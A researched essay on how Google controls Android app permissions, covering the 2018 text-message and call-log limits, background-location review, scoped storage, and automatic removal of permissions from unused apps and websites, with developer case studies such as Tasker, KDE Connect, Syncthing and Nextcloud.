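Google decides which apps in its Play store may ask Android users for some kinds of access, whereas Apple's tracking prompt leaves the decision to the user. If Google has refused to let a developer's app request access to text messages, a user can't grant that access even if they want to.

Google announced its limits on access to text messages and call logs in October 2018. Text messages are an obvious target for criminals because banks and other services use them to send one-time login codes, and an app that can read every message can read those codes.

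### The default-app rule

Under the new rule, only a user's default messaging app could read their text messages, and only their default calling app could read their call log. Google Play gave developers 90 days before it began enforcing the rule (Bankhead, 2018). The rule is a reasonable test of what users want, since someone who chooses an app as their default for messages is unlikely to be surprised that it reads them.

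Developers of other apps could remove the permissions or fill in a declaration form explaining why they needed them. On January 14, 2019, Google said it would spend the next few weeks removing apps whose developers had done neither. Those who had sent in the form had until March 9 to win approval or drop the permissions, according to Bankhead (2019), in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*. He listed what reviewers considered:

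- whether an average user would understand why this type of app needs full access
- how much the feature benefits the user
- how important the permission is to the app's main purpose
- what risks would follow if every app of this type had the access
- whether the developer could use something narrower

Google also publishes a list of exceptions, which it describes as temporary. They include backup, spam blocking, automation, emergency alerts, payments that rely on text messages, and syncing messages between devices. Call recorders, device locators, predictive keyboards and apps that control a phone remotely don't qualify. A listed use qualifies only if it is part of the app's "core functionality" (the app would be broken without it) and the developer has no other way to provide it.

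### Reading one message instead of all of them

Many apps requested access to text messages only to save the user from typing a one-time code. Google has a narrower tool for this, the SMS Retriever. For example, when a taxi company texts a code to confirm a new customer's phone number, it includes a short string that identifies its app. Google's software on the phone recognizes the string and passes that one message to the app, which needs no permission and cannot read the customer's other messages.

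Other common tasks have similar replacements:

| What the app does | With the broad permission | With the narrower tool |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms a phone number | Reads all text messages | Receives the one message meant for it |
| Invites a friend by text | Sends the message itself | Writes a draft that the user sends from their messaging app |
| Starts a phone call | Places the call itself | Opens the phone app with the number filled in |

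These require at most one extra tap from the user. But the SMS Retriever works only if the sender adds a string identifying the app to the message. A budgeting app that tracks spending through text alerts from several banks can't use it, because the banks write those alerts for their customers and don't include the app's string. Google's exceptions cover budgeting apps for this or a similar reason.

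### What a 98% fall means

Google's own account, *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* (Ahn, 2020), reports that the number of apps with access to text messages and call logs fell by 98%, and that the remaining 2% needed the data for their core function.

A 98% drop means that for every 1,000 apps that had this access before, about 20 had it afterward. Google did not publish the number of apps or say what happened to the other 980. Some had probably never used the permission, like the apps that Stowaway flagged, and others could switch to a narrower tool. Users of these apps lost little or nothing, but other apps lost a feature or left the store. The 98% figure doesn't show whether ten of the 980 apps became less useful or several hundred did.

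The figure also gives an app with 50 users the same weight as one with 50 million, covers only Google's store, and doesn't measure how much spying stopped. Kaspersky's *New Google Play policy cuts both ways* warned that criminals could get around the ban by adding a permitted function, such as spam blocking, to a malicious app.

### Apps with unusual uses

Tasker lets people automate almost anything on an Android phone, such as sending a text message when they leave work. In 2018, Google refused its developer's request for an exception to the limits on SMS and call log permissions. In the letter, which XDA Developers printed in *Google’s restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions are forcing some apps to abandon*, Google wrote that automating calls and messages was not an eligible use, and that other features the developer had listed were allowed but unnecessary for Tasker's core functionality.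 An app built to do whatever its user sets up has trouble passing this kind of test because no single feature is essential.

Tasker's developer, João Dias, made the refusal public. Android Central's *Tasker to lose SMS and call functionality in January 2019* (2018) reported that Google had added task automation to its exceptions by November 19. Tasker had its approval by early January. Smaller developers did not always benefit. Wakdev, which makes the app Droid Automation, applied under the new category and received only refusals. It removed the features that sent text messages and reacted to incoming ones, then asked its users to complain to Google instead of leaving bad ratings.

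The anti-theft app Cerberus also lost a feature, which let the owner of a lost or stolen phone send it commands by text message even if it had no internet connection. Google rejected the developer's request, according to Android Police's *Google's new SMS and call permission policy is crippling apps* (2019), and Cerberus dropped the text commands. Google had some reason to be cautious, because a stalker could also use an app that reveals a phone's location in reply to a text message. But the owners of stolen phones had no narrower tool, and Google's list still excludes device locators.

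KDE Connect links a phone to a computer so that people can, among other things, answer text messages from their desktop, a use that the exceptions to Google Play's limits explicitly allowed. Fella (2019) reports in *KDE Connect got removed from Google Play* that the developers applied for an exception, waited months and received a refusal with no explanation and no chance to talk to a person. Google removed the app in March 2019, and the developers brought it back without the text-message feature. OMG! Ubuntu suggested that the store listing might not have explained the feature well enough.

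Google approved the full version within days. Slashdot reported that the lead developer, Albert Vaca Cintora, partly credited a Twitter thread that got more than half a million impressions. Meanwhile, users could still get the full version from F-Droid, a separate app store. However, in October 2023, Google's malware scanner, Play Protect, removed KDE Connect from many people's phones, and one user reported losing a copy installed from F-Droid. In *Play Protect Removed KDE Connect from my phone*, Vaca Cintora (2023) said he had contacted Google but might never get a reply.

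Some developers had trouble even when they tried to comply with the rule. Miradore's *Issue with Android Client Not Available from Google Play* (2019) says the company had removed the permission in November, but its app disappeared from the store in February, possibly because of an older version. Miradore resolved the problem the same day. According to SlashGear's *Popular Titanium Backup Android App Gets Booted From Google Play Store* (2019), the developer of Titanium Backup also removed the permissions, but the declaration form kept appearing, and Google suspended the app after the developer had tried the form several times.

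These cases suggest that publicity helped. Tasker and KDE Connect won approval after their developers complained publicly, but an app with 2,000 users can't count on that kind of attention. The cases don't show how often Google's reviewers were wrong, because journalists wrote about popular apps and developers who complained.

### Location when the app is closed

In 2020, Google began requiring approval for apps that use a phone's location in the background, when the user isn't using the app. The policy also covered older versions of Android, according to TechRadar's *Google to evaluate Android apps requesting background location data*. New controls in the operating system, by contrast, reach only phones that get the update.

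An app now has to get past both Google and the user. Take an app that alerts parents when a child leaves school:

1. The developer fills in a form that names one feature and explains why it can't work without background location. A short video shows the feature in use.
2. Google approves or rejects the request.
3. The app tells the user that it collects location even when closed, and what for.
4. The phone shows its own prompt. Since Android 11, the most this prompt offers is access while the app is in use, so a user who wants to allow access all the time has to do so on a separate settings page.

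In step 2, reviewers ask whether the feature is central to the app and clearly valuable, whether users would expect it, and whether it could work with the app open. Google's *Understanding location in the background permissions* counts safety, health and fitness as significant benefits, while advertising, personalization, entertainment and convenience may count as minimal ones. The school alert would probably pass, unlike local news. Turn-by-turn navigation generally doesn't need this approval, because an app may keep using location for a task the user started, even after they switch to another app.

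Developers declare one feature on the form, but the approval covers the whole app. Google gives the example of a family app that uses background location to alert parents and also to tell people about nearby offers. It advises the developer to declare the alerts because they are more valuable to users. Google would refuse a request made only for advertising, but an app that qualifies for another reason may also use the location for ads if the developer discloses this and follows Google's advertising rules. The review therefore keeps out apps with no good reason to track people in the background, but does less to limit what approved apps do.

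There seems to be no public figure for how many apps gave up background location, but there is a little evidence about users. Wccftech's *Play Store Apps Will Need Approval From Google for Background Location Access* reports Google's claim that more than half of Android 10 users had chosen "only while the app is in use" for most permissions. The article paraphrases Google loosely, but the claim fits with what Cao and colleagues observed for location. The store's review therefore matters most for people who would have allowed background access.

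### Whose judgment is better

A reviewer knows things that a user doesn't. A user looking at a permission prompt is unlikely to know that an app could confirm their phone number without reading their messages, and can't weigh the risk of giving every similar app the same access. The reviewer's decision also applies to every user, including the many who approve requests they didn't expect.

On the other hand, users know what they want an app for. Google asks whether an average user would understand the request, but people who install Tasker aren't average users and may understand why it needs their messages. Google's mistakes also affect more people. If it wrongly refuses an app, all of the app's users lose the feature and only the developer can appeal, whereas a user who answers a prompt wrongly affects only themselves and can change the setting later.

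Google could have let determined users grant rejected apps access through a switch deep in the phone's settings, as Android does for access to notifications. Cerberus users who wanted its text commands could then have kept them. However, scammers could also have talked victims through turning on the switch over the phone. That risk is a good argument for a firm rule, but it doesn't justify slow or unexplained decisions about uses the rule allows.

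Google reviews apps that compete with its own. Its phone and messaging apps are the defaults on many Android phones, so it benefits from a rule that favors default apps. It also offers its own backup and lost-phone services. Bankhead wrote that reviewers applied the same criteria to dozens of Google's apps, but outsiders can't check this. None of the refusals above is clear evidence that Google was protecting its products, and most look more like reviewers applying a vague test too literally.

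### The rules in 2026

The default-app rule was still in force in 2026. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* also lets the phone's default assistant request text messages and call logs. Developers may not use this data for advertising or try to obtain it by other means. If a user refuses access, the developer must make a reasonable effort to keep the app working, for example by letting the user type in a phone number. Google reviews requests for access to all of a phone's files in a similar way.

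On January 27, 2027, Google will end an exception that lets apps confirm a phone number by calling it and then looking for the call in the log. Google's *Policy Deadlines* tells developers of these apps to switch to the SMS Retriever or another tool. Under the exception, developers could easily learn to write an acceptable declaration form. Truecaller's *Google Play Store app permissions declaration* gave its customers tips on justifying access to the call log, including suggested wording.

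On the same date, Google will tighten its rules on precise location. Apps designed for Android 17 or later will have to use a new location button for occasional requests, such as finding a nearby shop. Help Net Security's *Google Play is changing how Android apps access your contacts and location* (2026) explains that developers who need lasting access to precise location must submit a declaration. As with text messages, Google is providing a narrower tool and requiring developers to justify broader access.

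The 2026 policy also restricts AI agents. Android's accessibility interface, designed for people with disabilities, lets an app read the screen and press buttons in other apps. Google bars any app that "autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions" from using it. Developers can instead make particular actions available to agents through a system called AppFunctions. From April 2027, Google will forbid developers to use AppFunctions to deceive or manipulate an agent.

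## Android scoped storage and the apps it broke

Google Play could limit text message access to a default app because most people use only one app to read their texts. Files are harder to restrict this way, since a photo editor, a messaging app and a backup service may all need the same picture. Google instead changed how Android apps share files, introducing scoped storage with Android 10 in 2019. Most apps could avoid the change until 2021.

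### One permission for nearly every file

Android kept photos, downloads and documents in shared storage, outside the apps' sandboxes, so that one app could open what another had saved. *An Empirical Study on Android for Saving Non-shared Data on Public Storage* (2014) describes how weakly this area was protected. One permission let an app read everything in it, and another let it write anywhere in it. An app that needed to open a single photo could therefore also read a scanned passport in the downloads folder. Many apps also kept their own working files in shared storage, and any app with the read permission could read those too.

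Write access was also dangerous. *PolyScope* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack that the security company Check Point reported. A malicious app waits until another app has saved some of its program code to shared storage, then replaces that code with its own before the other app installs it.

### What replaced it

Google wanted to stop apps from changing or deleting people's files without permission, and to protect downloaded documents and the hidden details in photos, according to Google's *Scoped storage*. An app can now reach files in several ways:

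- It can read and write its own files without any permission.
- With a media permission, it can read photos, videos or music that other apps have saved. It generally needs the user's consent to change or delete them.
- Through the system file picker, it can open a file or folder that the user selects.
- Through the photo picker, which Google added with Android 13 in 2022, it receives only the photos and videos that the user selects, and needs no permission.
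- With a special permission called "All files access", it can read and write almost everything in shared storage. The user has to turn this on in the phone's settings.

An app in Google's store also needs Google's approval to use all files access. Google's *Use of all files access (MANAGE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE) permission* lists the permitted uses, which include file managers, backup, virus scanning, document management, searching the phone and moving data to a new phone. Google refuses apps that need only photos or videos, or that have the user choose individual files. It may make a temporary exception if using narrower tools would seriously damage an app's most important features.

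Android 11's labels for file access were confusing. The settings listed apps with the ordinary read permission under "Allowed for all files", according to Google's *Storage updates in Android 11*, although these apps did not have "All files access".

### Selecting as a form of permission

Someone attaching a photo to a message has to select it anyway. With a picker, the system also uses that selection to determine which app should get which photo, so a separate permission prompt is unnecessary.

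*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended this idea from files to the camera, location, clipboard and other resources. It proposed that the system supply small controls, called access control gadgets, for developers to place inside their apps. A camera gadget looks like an ordinary shutter button, but it belongs to the system. When the user taps it, the system takes one picture and passes it to the app. Chrome's permission button for websites works similarly, though it still shows a prompt after the click.

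The design depends on the user having meant to tap the gadget, so the system prevents apps from drawing over gadgets or generating fake taps. It disables a gadget if anything covers part of it, and enables it only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app can't place one under a finger that is already moving. An app could draw a fake gadget, but tapping it would grant no access.

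The researchers' file picker limits access more than most pickers do. Each app that stores files displays its own files inside the picker, and the chosen file goes straight to the app that requested it, so the picker itself never gets access to the file.

To see how many apps could work this way, the team examined 100 popular Android apps in November 2011. In 91 of them, every feature that needed a sensitive resource could get access when the user did something, such as tapping a button. The other nine needed some access without any user action, for example to update the weather or make regular backups. The researchers estimated that only five would need permanent access if users could also schedule access through the system and apps could display content, such as a calendar, without reading it.

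The survey covered the camera, microphone, location, calls, texts, contacts and calendar, but not files, so the 95% figure does not show how many apps could work with only a file picker.

The researchers also asked 186 people what they thought apps could do. In one example, an app sends a text message when the user misses a call. 62% wrongly believed that the app could send texts only after a missed call, and 74% thought it should be limited that way. Most participants were men, so the percentages may not hold for smartphone users in general. Still, many people already seem to expect something like user-driven access.

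Gadgets don't prevent every trick. Roesner and colleagues note that a malicious game of tic-tac-toe could use location gadgets as its circles, so a player would share their location with every move. They argue that this would at least show clear malicious intent, which is harder to prove when a developer merely requests too many permissions.

### When no one is there to select

A picker works less well for a task that has to run unattended. Suppose someone has a folder called "House" containing 60 photos, 15 PDFs and five spreadsheets, and wants an app to back it up every night. The result depends on which kind of access the app has:

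| Kind of access | What the user does first | What happens each night |
|---|---|---|
| Old storage permission | Answers one prompt | The app copies all 80 files and any new ones |
| Media permission | Answers one prompt | The app copies the photos but can't see the other 20 files |
| Individual files from the picker | Selects 80 files | The app copies those files but misses new ones |
| A folder from the picker | Selects the folder | The app copies everything in it, perhaps more slowly |
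| All files access | Turns on a setting | The app copies everything, if Google has approved it for the store |

The folder picker works well for this one folder because it gives the app lasting access to everything the task needs and nothing else. Backing up the whole phone is harder. Since Android 11, users can no longer choose the top level of the phone's storage or its main downloads folder in the picker. They have to select other folders one at a time, and if they later create a folder outside those, they have to select it too.

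The folder picker can also slow apps down. An app that uses it has to list and open files through a system service, which can take much longer when there are thousands of them. Google acknowledges that some apps can't do their main job efficiently with the narrower tools. Programs first written for desktop computers also rely on ordinary file paths, which the picker does not provide, so their developers may have to rewrite much of the code that handles files.

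A picker is poorly suited to searching because people search when they don't know where something is. A virus scanner can't rely on one either, since few people would know which file is infected. Roesner and colleagues built search into their picker, though, by sending the user's query to each app and letting the user choose from the results. This gives an app the file the user was looking for but leaves little room for a separate search app that works differently.

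They also suggested letting the user schedule backups through a system control, for example every 12 hours, and giving the app access only at those times. Android's folder picker has no such limit, so an app can read the chosen folder at any time until the user withdraws access. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* suggests that apps might not need a separate prompt for things people do themselves, but that background access should have its own authorization.

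### Delays and opt-outs

Developers objected to scoped storage, and some signed a petition asking Google to rethink it. Android Central's *What is Scoped Storage in Android?* explains that Google then made it optional in Android 10. A developer could opt out with one line in the app's manifest.

Google's next deadline depended on an app's target, the version of Android its developer says it was built for, because phones apply some rules only to apps that target a recent version. Android Police (2020) reported in February that apps could keep the old kind of access on Android 11 as long as they still targeted Android 10. Google also promised the all-files permission for file managers and backup apps.

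Android 11 came out in September 2020, before apps could use the permission. Google had said in July that they would have to wait until early 2021, for reasons related to COVID-19, and had advised developers who needed it to keep targeting Android 10, according to Android Police (2020). The developer of one file-syncing app complained in *Info: Syncthing-Fork no longer published via Google Play* that he had a working version with the new permission but Google Play would not accept it until January.

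Google began letting developers apply for all-files access on May 5, 2021. It warned that it would remove apps that requested this access without a permitted use, Android Police (2021) reported. From August, new apps in the store could no longer target Android 10, according to Zebra's *Scoped Storage with Enterprise Applications*.

Another opt-out let an app keep its old access after an update while it moved the user's files. A new installation of the same version did not get that access. CommonsWare's *Extending the Opt-Out*, part of a guide for developers, recommended against using this opt-out because the same version could behave differently for two people.

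These delays gave developers time to adapt but also rewarded those who put off the work. By 2026, developers could no longer wait. Since August 31, new apps and updates in Google's store have had to target Android 16, according to Capawesome, which makes tools for app developers.

### File managers

Scoped storage conflicted with the purpose of a file manager, which is to show people all their files. In January 2021, while Google's exemption was still on hold, the file manager X-plore avoided the new limits by targeting an older version of Android. Some games download very large data files after installation, and people with slow or limited internet connections used to copy these from one phone to another. Android Police (2021) expected this group to notice the limits, but thought most people never would.

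The all-files permission restored most of the access that file managers had lost, and they are first on Google's list of permitted uses. But Android 11 also blocked access to other apps' own folders in shared storage, including those that hold game data. An ordinary file manager cannot open these folders through either the picker or the all-files permission. File managers lost this access permanently, but the restriction also protects apps whose developers had stored private data there.

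### Syncthing

Syncthing is a free program that keeps folders identical on several devices without storing the files on a company's servers. It needs to detect changes in any folder the user has chosen, and its core is a compiled program that works with ordinary files. It had two main Android versions, the official app and Syncthing-Fork, which a separate developer maintained.

Syncthing's official Android app had trouble passing Google's review. In the thread *Info: No releases on google play for now*, a maintainer said he had used Google's own criteria to explain why the app needed its permissions. He had also asked what was wrong with his explanation, but received only standard replies. The app disappeared from Google Play in 2024, according to It's FOSS's *Syncthing's Android App is Going Away*.

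In October 2024, Simon Frei announced in *Discontinuing syncthing-android* that the app's last release would be in December. He blamed Google, which had made publishing "something between hard and impossible", and a long lack of active maintenance and significant development. Without releases in the store, he no longer had enough motivation to keep the app going. Scoped storage made a volunteer's unpaid work harder at a time when few others were helping, but it was not the only reason the app ended.

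Syncthing-Fork's first dispute with Google, in 2020, was about location. The app let people limit syncing to certain Wi-Fi networks, and Android treats network names as location data. Its developer, who uses the name Catfriend1, says in *Big G disallowed the app on the store* that after he removed the location permission, Google still rejected the app for not explaining why it needed that permission.

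Google told the developer of a sync app that the app did not need access to all of the phone's storage and should use something like the system file picker. In November 2023 he decided to close his developer account, saying he would rather spend his time fixing bugs than explaining why a sync app needs access to files.

A new publisher took over the fork's store page in 2025 and won approval for all-files access. Catfriend1 did not expect the approval to last. In *An interesting tidbit about Google restricting all file access permissions on Android*, he said Google had revoked the permission before when a major new version of Android came out. Google sometimes restored it quickly, but on one occasion he appealed for months without success. The fork was still in the store in 2026, with about 436,000 installs by AppGoblin's estimate.

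Syncthing's users could therefore still sync their files, though many had to change apps. The transfer also carried a risk because, as with browser extensions that change hands, people who had trusted one developer with all their files now depended on another. Catfriend1 later wrote in *Does anyone know why syncthing-fork is no longer available on Github?* that the new publisher had no history with the project when they applied and that he had agreed in good faith. This is not evidence that the publisher did anything wrong.

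### Nextcloud

Nextcloud makes software that lets people and organizations run their own cloud storage, an alternative to services such as Google Drive. Its Android app could automatically upload any kind of file. According to Nextcloud, Google refused an update in September 2024 and told the company to give up all-files access or use a narrower tool. The company appealed several times, then removed the permission because it needed to release bug fixes.

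In January 2025, after Google had removed a broad permission from the Nextcloud app, the developer Tobias Kaminsky told users that the app could now automatically upload only photos and videos, even from folders they had chosen themselves. Users also had to grant a new location permission if they wanted their photos uploaded with the place where they were taken.

Neowin's *Google reverses course after blocking Nextcloud Files app* reports that Google had cited security concerns. Nextcloud doubted this, saying that several large companies' apps, including Google's own, still had the permission. Nextcloud accused Google of using its control of Android to weaken a competitor.

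Nextcloud was partly wrong to say that the system Google recommended couldn't be used for uploads because it was for sharing Nextcloud's files with other apps. CommonsWare's *Storage Shifts* explains that the system can also let the user choose a folder for an app to read and write. Nextcloud could probably have used this to upload some folders of mixed files, but it would still have been a poor replacement for people who wanted to upload their downloads folder or everything on their phone.

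Nextcloud published its complaint in May 2025, and the press covered it. On May 15, Google offered to restore the permission, and Nextcloud began preparing an update with the missing features. TechRadar's *Google backs down and restores Nextcloud app permission* originally reported the block and was updated with the news. The loss was temporary, but months of private appeals had achieved nothing. Public attention seems to have helped, as it did for Tasker and KDE Connect.

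### Security gained and usefulness lost

Lee and colleagues provide the best measurement of what scoped storage protects. They analyzed the access rules on fresh installs of Android and counted attack operations, which are ways the rules let an app tamper with a file that a more trusted program uses. The table gives the counts for shared storage on two phones. Android 9 predates scoped storage.

| Phone | Android 9 | Android 11 | Android 12 |
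|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 3a | 527 | 241 | 219 |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 | 11,336 | 3,219 | 1,906 |

By Android 11, the count had fallen by 54% on the Pixel and 72% on the Galaxy. One reason is that most apps can no longer open files another app has planted for them, which by default prevents the attack Check Point described.

Some preinstalled apps still used the old kind of access. On a OnePlus phone with Android 11, the researchers found that the manufacturer saved system updates in a part of shared storage that apps with this access could change. A malicious app could have replaced an update before the phone installed it, and possibly gained full control of the phone. The researchers estimated that if every app followed the new rules, attack operations would fall by a further 12% to 28%, and the number of apps that could carry them out would fall by at least 36% on Google's phones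 and 65% on the others. The remaining apps were file managers with broad access.

These figures count opportunities for tampering, not actual attacks, and they don't measure how much less apps can spy on people's documents. A count of the apps that could read nearly all shared files before and after the change would help measure that, but none seems to be public. Google did publish such a count for text messages and call logs.

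Scoped storage probably improved security a lot, with little inconvenience to most people. Someone who only shares photos or opens attachments can do so through a picker with no loss of function. The change mainly caused problems for people who sync or back up their files with independent tools, and for the developers of those tools.

Much of that harm was avoidable. Android had a permission that let Syncthing and Nextcloud work as before, and Nextcloud's full version kept working for people who installed it from F-Droid. Google's rules allow all-files access for backup apps that need to reach many folders automatically, and a sync app needs nearly the same access. Each approval adds an app that could expose all of a user's files if an attacker took it over, but the file managers that Google approves carry the same risk. That risk also doesn't explain why Google refused Nextcloud in September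 and accepted it the following May.

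## Automatic removal of permissions from unused apps

An app usually keeps its permissions long after people stop using it. Someone may give a parking app access to their location on a day trip and never open it again, but the app keeps that access. With Android 11 in 2020, Google began removing permissions from apps that had not been used for a few months. Users can grant the permissions again if they return to the app.

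In an April 2020 preview of Android 11, automatic removal of permissions from unused apps was an optional setting that was off by default, according to Android Police's *Android 11 can automatically revoke permissions from unused apps* (2020). It would probably have helped few people beyond those who already managed their permissions. In the final release, Google turned it on by default for every app that targeted Android 11 or later, and users could turn it on themselves for older apps.

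In *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, Visontay and Jiang (2021) announced that Google would extend the feature to phones running Android 6 through 10. Google delivered it through Google Play services, its own software on those phones, so owners did not need a new version of Android. The Register's *Google extends right-to-be-forgotten to app permissions on older Android devices* (2021) estimated that the change would affect about 2 billion devices. Google planned to start in December 2021 but moved the date to January 2022, according to XDA Developers' *Google will expand the permission auto-reset feature to Android 6.0+ devices* (2021).

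### What counts as use

Google says only that an app loses its permissions after "a few months" without use. A spokesperson confirmed to The Register that the company was deliberately vague so that developers could not game the system. But a copy of Android's code kept by the e Foundation shows a default of 90 days, and the notice on some users' phones said three months.

According to Google's *App hibernation*, the waiting period restarts whenever the user opens the app, uses its widget or taps one of its notifications. Dismissing a notification doesn't restart it, and neither do scheduled jobs or alarms. If they did, an app could keep its permissions indefinitely by running a job every night. Wijesekera and colleagues found that much background activity happens out of the user's sight, so it is a poor sign that anyone wants the app.

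Android treats an app as used when another app or the operating system connects to it, because people use keyboards and password managers without opening them. As written, this rule might also let two apps from the same developer keep their permissions by connecting to each other.

When the time is up, Android resets all of the app's runtime permissions, such as those for location, contacts and the camera. The effect is the same as if the user had denied each one in the settings. Permissions that Android grants without a prompt, such as internet access, stay in place.

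Android 12 added hibernation in 2021. When an app has gone unused for the same period, the phone also stops it, so it can't run in the background or receive push notifications, even urgent ones. The phone deletes the app's temporary files and some of its compiled code to free up space, but keeps the user's data. It notifies the user which apps are hibernating, with a link to a settings page where they can open or delete them.

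### One trip and a year's gap

Suppose a visitor to Lisbon installs a tram app on a phone running a recent version of Android. They let the app access their location, read their photos to find a saved ticket, and send notifications.

| Date | What happens | The app's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| June 10, 2025 | The visitor uses the app for a day | Location, photos, notifications |
| July 20 | The app sends an offer, which the visitor dismisses | No change, and the 90 days keep running |
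| September 8 | Android resets the permissions, stops the app and notifies the visitor | None |
| December 1 | The tram company sends another offer, which the phone does not deliver | None |
| June 10, 2026 | The visitor opens the app, taps "Nearest stop" and allows location when asked | Location |

Without the reset, the app would have had access to the visitor's photos for the whole year, though the visitor needed it for only one day. The reset shortened this to 90 days. That would still have been plenty of time for a malicious update to copy the photos, and removing a permission doesn't bring back data that has already left the phone.

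The visitor lost very little. They restored location access with one tap on a runtime prompt, when the reason for it was obvious, and never had to think about photo access again. Hibernation is slightly more trouble for the developer, because Android does not restore jobs and alerts the app scheduled before hibernating. If the visitor had set a reminder for the last tram, the app would have to schedule it again.

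### Old permissions that few people review

Visontay and Jiang argue for automatic removal because people with dozens of apps find it hard to keep track of the permissions they have granted. The Android Open Source Project, which publishes Android's code and documentation, says an average user installs more than 50 apps and leaves many of them unused for long periods. It does not say how many permissions those apps hold, and there seems to be no public measurement of this.

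Google reported in May 2021 that Android had reset permissions for 8.5 million apps in the previous 14 days (N-Marandi, 2021, *What's new in Android Privacy*). This presumably counts copies of apps on individual phones. The Register estimated that September that about a quarter of the world's 3 billion active Android devices had Android 11 or later. That is 750 million devices, so the resets would be about one for every 90 devices in two weeks.

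That figure leaves out most of the problem. In May 2021 the reset applied by default only to apps that targeted Android 11, and Google did not yet require new apps to do so. The figure also covers only apps that reached the limit in one fortnight, so it doesn't measure how many unused apps had built up on people's phones over the years.

The evidence that people seldom revoke permissions by hand is slightly better. In the month-long study by Cao and colleagues, participants used the settings to withhold access only about 1,100 times, or two times for every three participants. The study doesn't show how many of these decisions involved apps that people had stopped using.

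Bonné and colleagues asked people about access their apps already had and found that some were not content with permissions they had left in place.

### Apps that work without being opened

The reset works poorly for apps that are meant to work in the background. A parent might set up a family-safety app once and expect it to report a child's location for years. If the child never opens the app, it can look the same as one that nobody wants.

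Android automatically exempts some of these apps, including apps in a work profile (a separate area of the phone that an employer manages), apps that control a company's devices, certain apps from mobile carriers, and apps with no icon on the home screen or app list. Later Android code, which the e Foundation also hosts, lets device-management software exempt other apps.

Other developers have to ask the user for an exemption. Google suggests this for apps that report family members' locations, sync data with a server, or connect to a watch or television. The app explains why it needs one and opens a settings page, where the user has to turn off a switch. The switch was called "Remove permissions if app isn't used" in Android 11 and "Remove permissions and free up space" in Android 12, and has been called "Pause app activity if unused" since Android 13. On phones with Android 6 through 10,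 it is several menus down in the Play Store app. A parent following instructions written for another phone could easily miss it.

Google considered letting developers exempt their own apps. An early version of Android's code, recorded in a change by the e Foundation, let a developer declare that users could face "severe consequences" if the app lost its permissions, for example because it affected their safety. The app would then have been exempt by default, though users could still have overruled the exemption and the declaration might have led to extra review before publication. Google later dropped the idea, and according to the current code, the declaration has no effect.

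Many developers would have had a reason to claim the exemption, so Google would have needed reviewers to check the claims. Such reviews can go badly for apps with unusual uses, as Google's review of access to text messages showed. Leaving the decision to users avoids this problem, but they may not realize that their safety app will stop working if they do nothing.

CommonsWare's *Automatic Permission Removal* expresses less concern. It argues that well-written apps should cope, partly because users could already revoke permissions by hand and partly because people use good apps often enough to avoid the reset. The first reason is sound because developers have had to plan for revocation since 2015. The second doesn't hold for a smoke alarm's app, which may be working well even if nobody has needed to open it for a year.

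### Complaints, but few measurements

Rave Mobile Safety, which makes safety apps, warns users in *Android App Hibernation* that a hibernating app can't receive push notifications. Even after the user reopens the app, it can't send notifications until the user turns that permission back on in the settings. Someone who misses Android's notice about hibernation may learn of the problem only when an emergency alert doesn't arrive.

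Other complaints came from people who rarely use an app but want it ready when they do. VanguardLH (2022), in *Play Protect removing permissions on old apps*, had two apps for reading a car's fault codes and used them about once a year, when a warning light came on. He objected to the phone automatically treating this as too seldom. He would probably have had to answer only a prompt or two, though at an irritating moment. In billauer.co.il's *Android 12*, a blogger wanted to disable the feature for every app at once but could find only the switches for individual apps.

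These scattered complaints don't show how often the reset causes trouble. Google has not said how many people restore a permission after losing it, how many exempt an app, or how many background apps stop working without anyone noticing. The first number would be the most useful. If people restored only one in a hundred of the permissions Android removed, that would be good evidence that the rest were unwanted, though it wouldn't account for people who never found out that an app had stopped.

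### Websites that people no longer visit

Chrome has a similar feature for websites. Google announced in *New performance and safety features are coming to Chrome* that Safety Check would remove permissions such as location and microphone access from sites the user had not visited in a long time. The limit is 60 days in the *unused site permissions manager* (2025), part of Chromium's open-source code.

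Restoring access can be even easier than on Android. Chrome lists the permissions it has removed, and for about a month the user can restore all of a site's permissions at once. Chrome then exempts that site from future removals. If the user does nothing, the site can request permissions again on their next visit. Chrome also records how many days pass before users restore a site's permissions, so Google should know how often 60 days is too short. It doesn't seem to have published the results.

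Mozilla has been testing its own version in Firefox, and its choices are more cautious:

| | Android | Chrome | Firefox (test versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without use | 90 days by default | 60 days | 13 months |
| What counts as use | Opening the app, tapping its notification or widget, or a connection from another app | Visiting the site | Clicking or typing on the site |
| If there is no record of use | Not stated | Keeps the permission | Keeps the permission |

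Firefox's thirteen-month limit is long enough for a site that someone uses once a year, such as one for filing taxes by video call, to keep its permissions. But it also leaves forgotten permissions in place about six times as long as Chrome does. According to Mozilla's *Unused Permission Expiry*, the feature was on only in Nightly, the browser's experimental edition. Firefox has to record when the user last interacted with each site, which is sensitive information. It doesn't record private browsing, and it deletes a site's record once the site has no permissions left.

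Notifications need a different test, because people may want them from a site they never visit, such as a shop sending delivery updates. Chrome therefore removes the notification permission only from sites that send many notifications and get very little response. Agarwal reports in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* that users interact with fewer than 1% of all notifications. In Google's tests, people received far fewer notifications but clicked on almost as many as before. Sites that sent fewer notifications got more clicks, which fits the argument by Felt and colleagues that apps compete for users' limited attention.

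This is the best evidence that automatic removal can do users little harm, but Google ran the tests itself and gave no exact figures. Counting clicks also misses part of what notifications are for, because someone can get what they need by reading a storm warning and closing it without clicking through.

### A sign of disuse and a way back

Automatic removal depends on the phone or browser detecting when someone has stopped using an app or site, which is easy to get wrong. In *Revert "Temporarily make false auto revokations more visible in droidfood"*, a change to Android's code, Susla mentions "false revocations" that Google had found in internal testing and traced to their cause. The Android Open Source Project warns that phone makers can also make the system less accurate by changing what counts as use or adding new ways to wake an app.

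Automatic removal will sometimes take away a permission that an app still needs, so the app must be able to ask for it again easily. The tram app can do this because the visitor is holding the phone and wants directions. A safety app may need its permission when nobody is looking at the screen, and the consequences of not having it can be very serious. A shorter wait before removal is therefore reasonable for an app that works only when someone opens it, while a background app needs an exemption or a warning that the user can't easily miss.

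The rule also doesn't remove old permissions from apps that people still use. Someone who gives a messaging app access to their location so a friend can find them at a festival may leave that access in place for years if they send messages every day. Android could instead remove individual permissions that an app hasn't used for a while. But that would give apps a reason to check the user's location every night, since doing so would preserve the permission even if the user had forgotten granting it.

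## Indicators and dashboards that show what apps access

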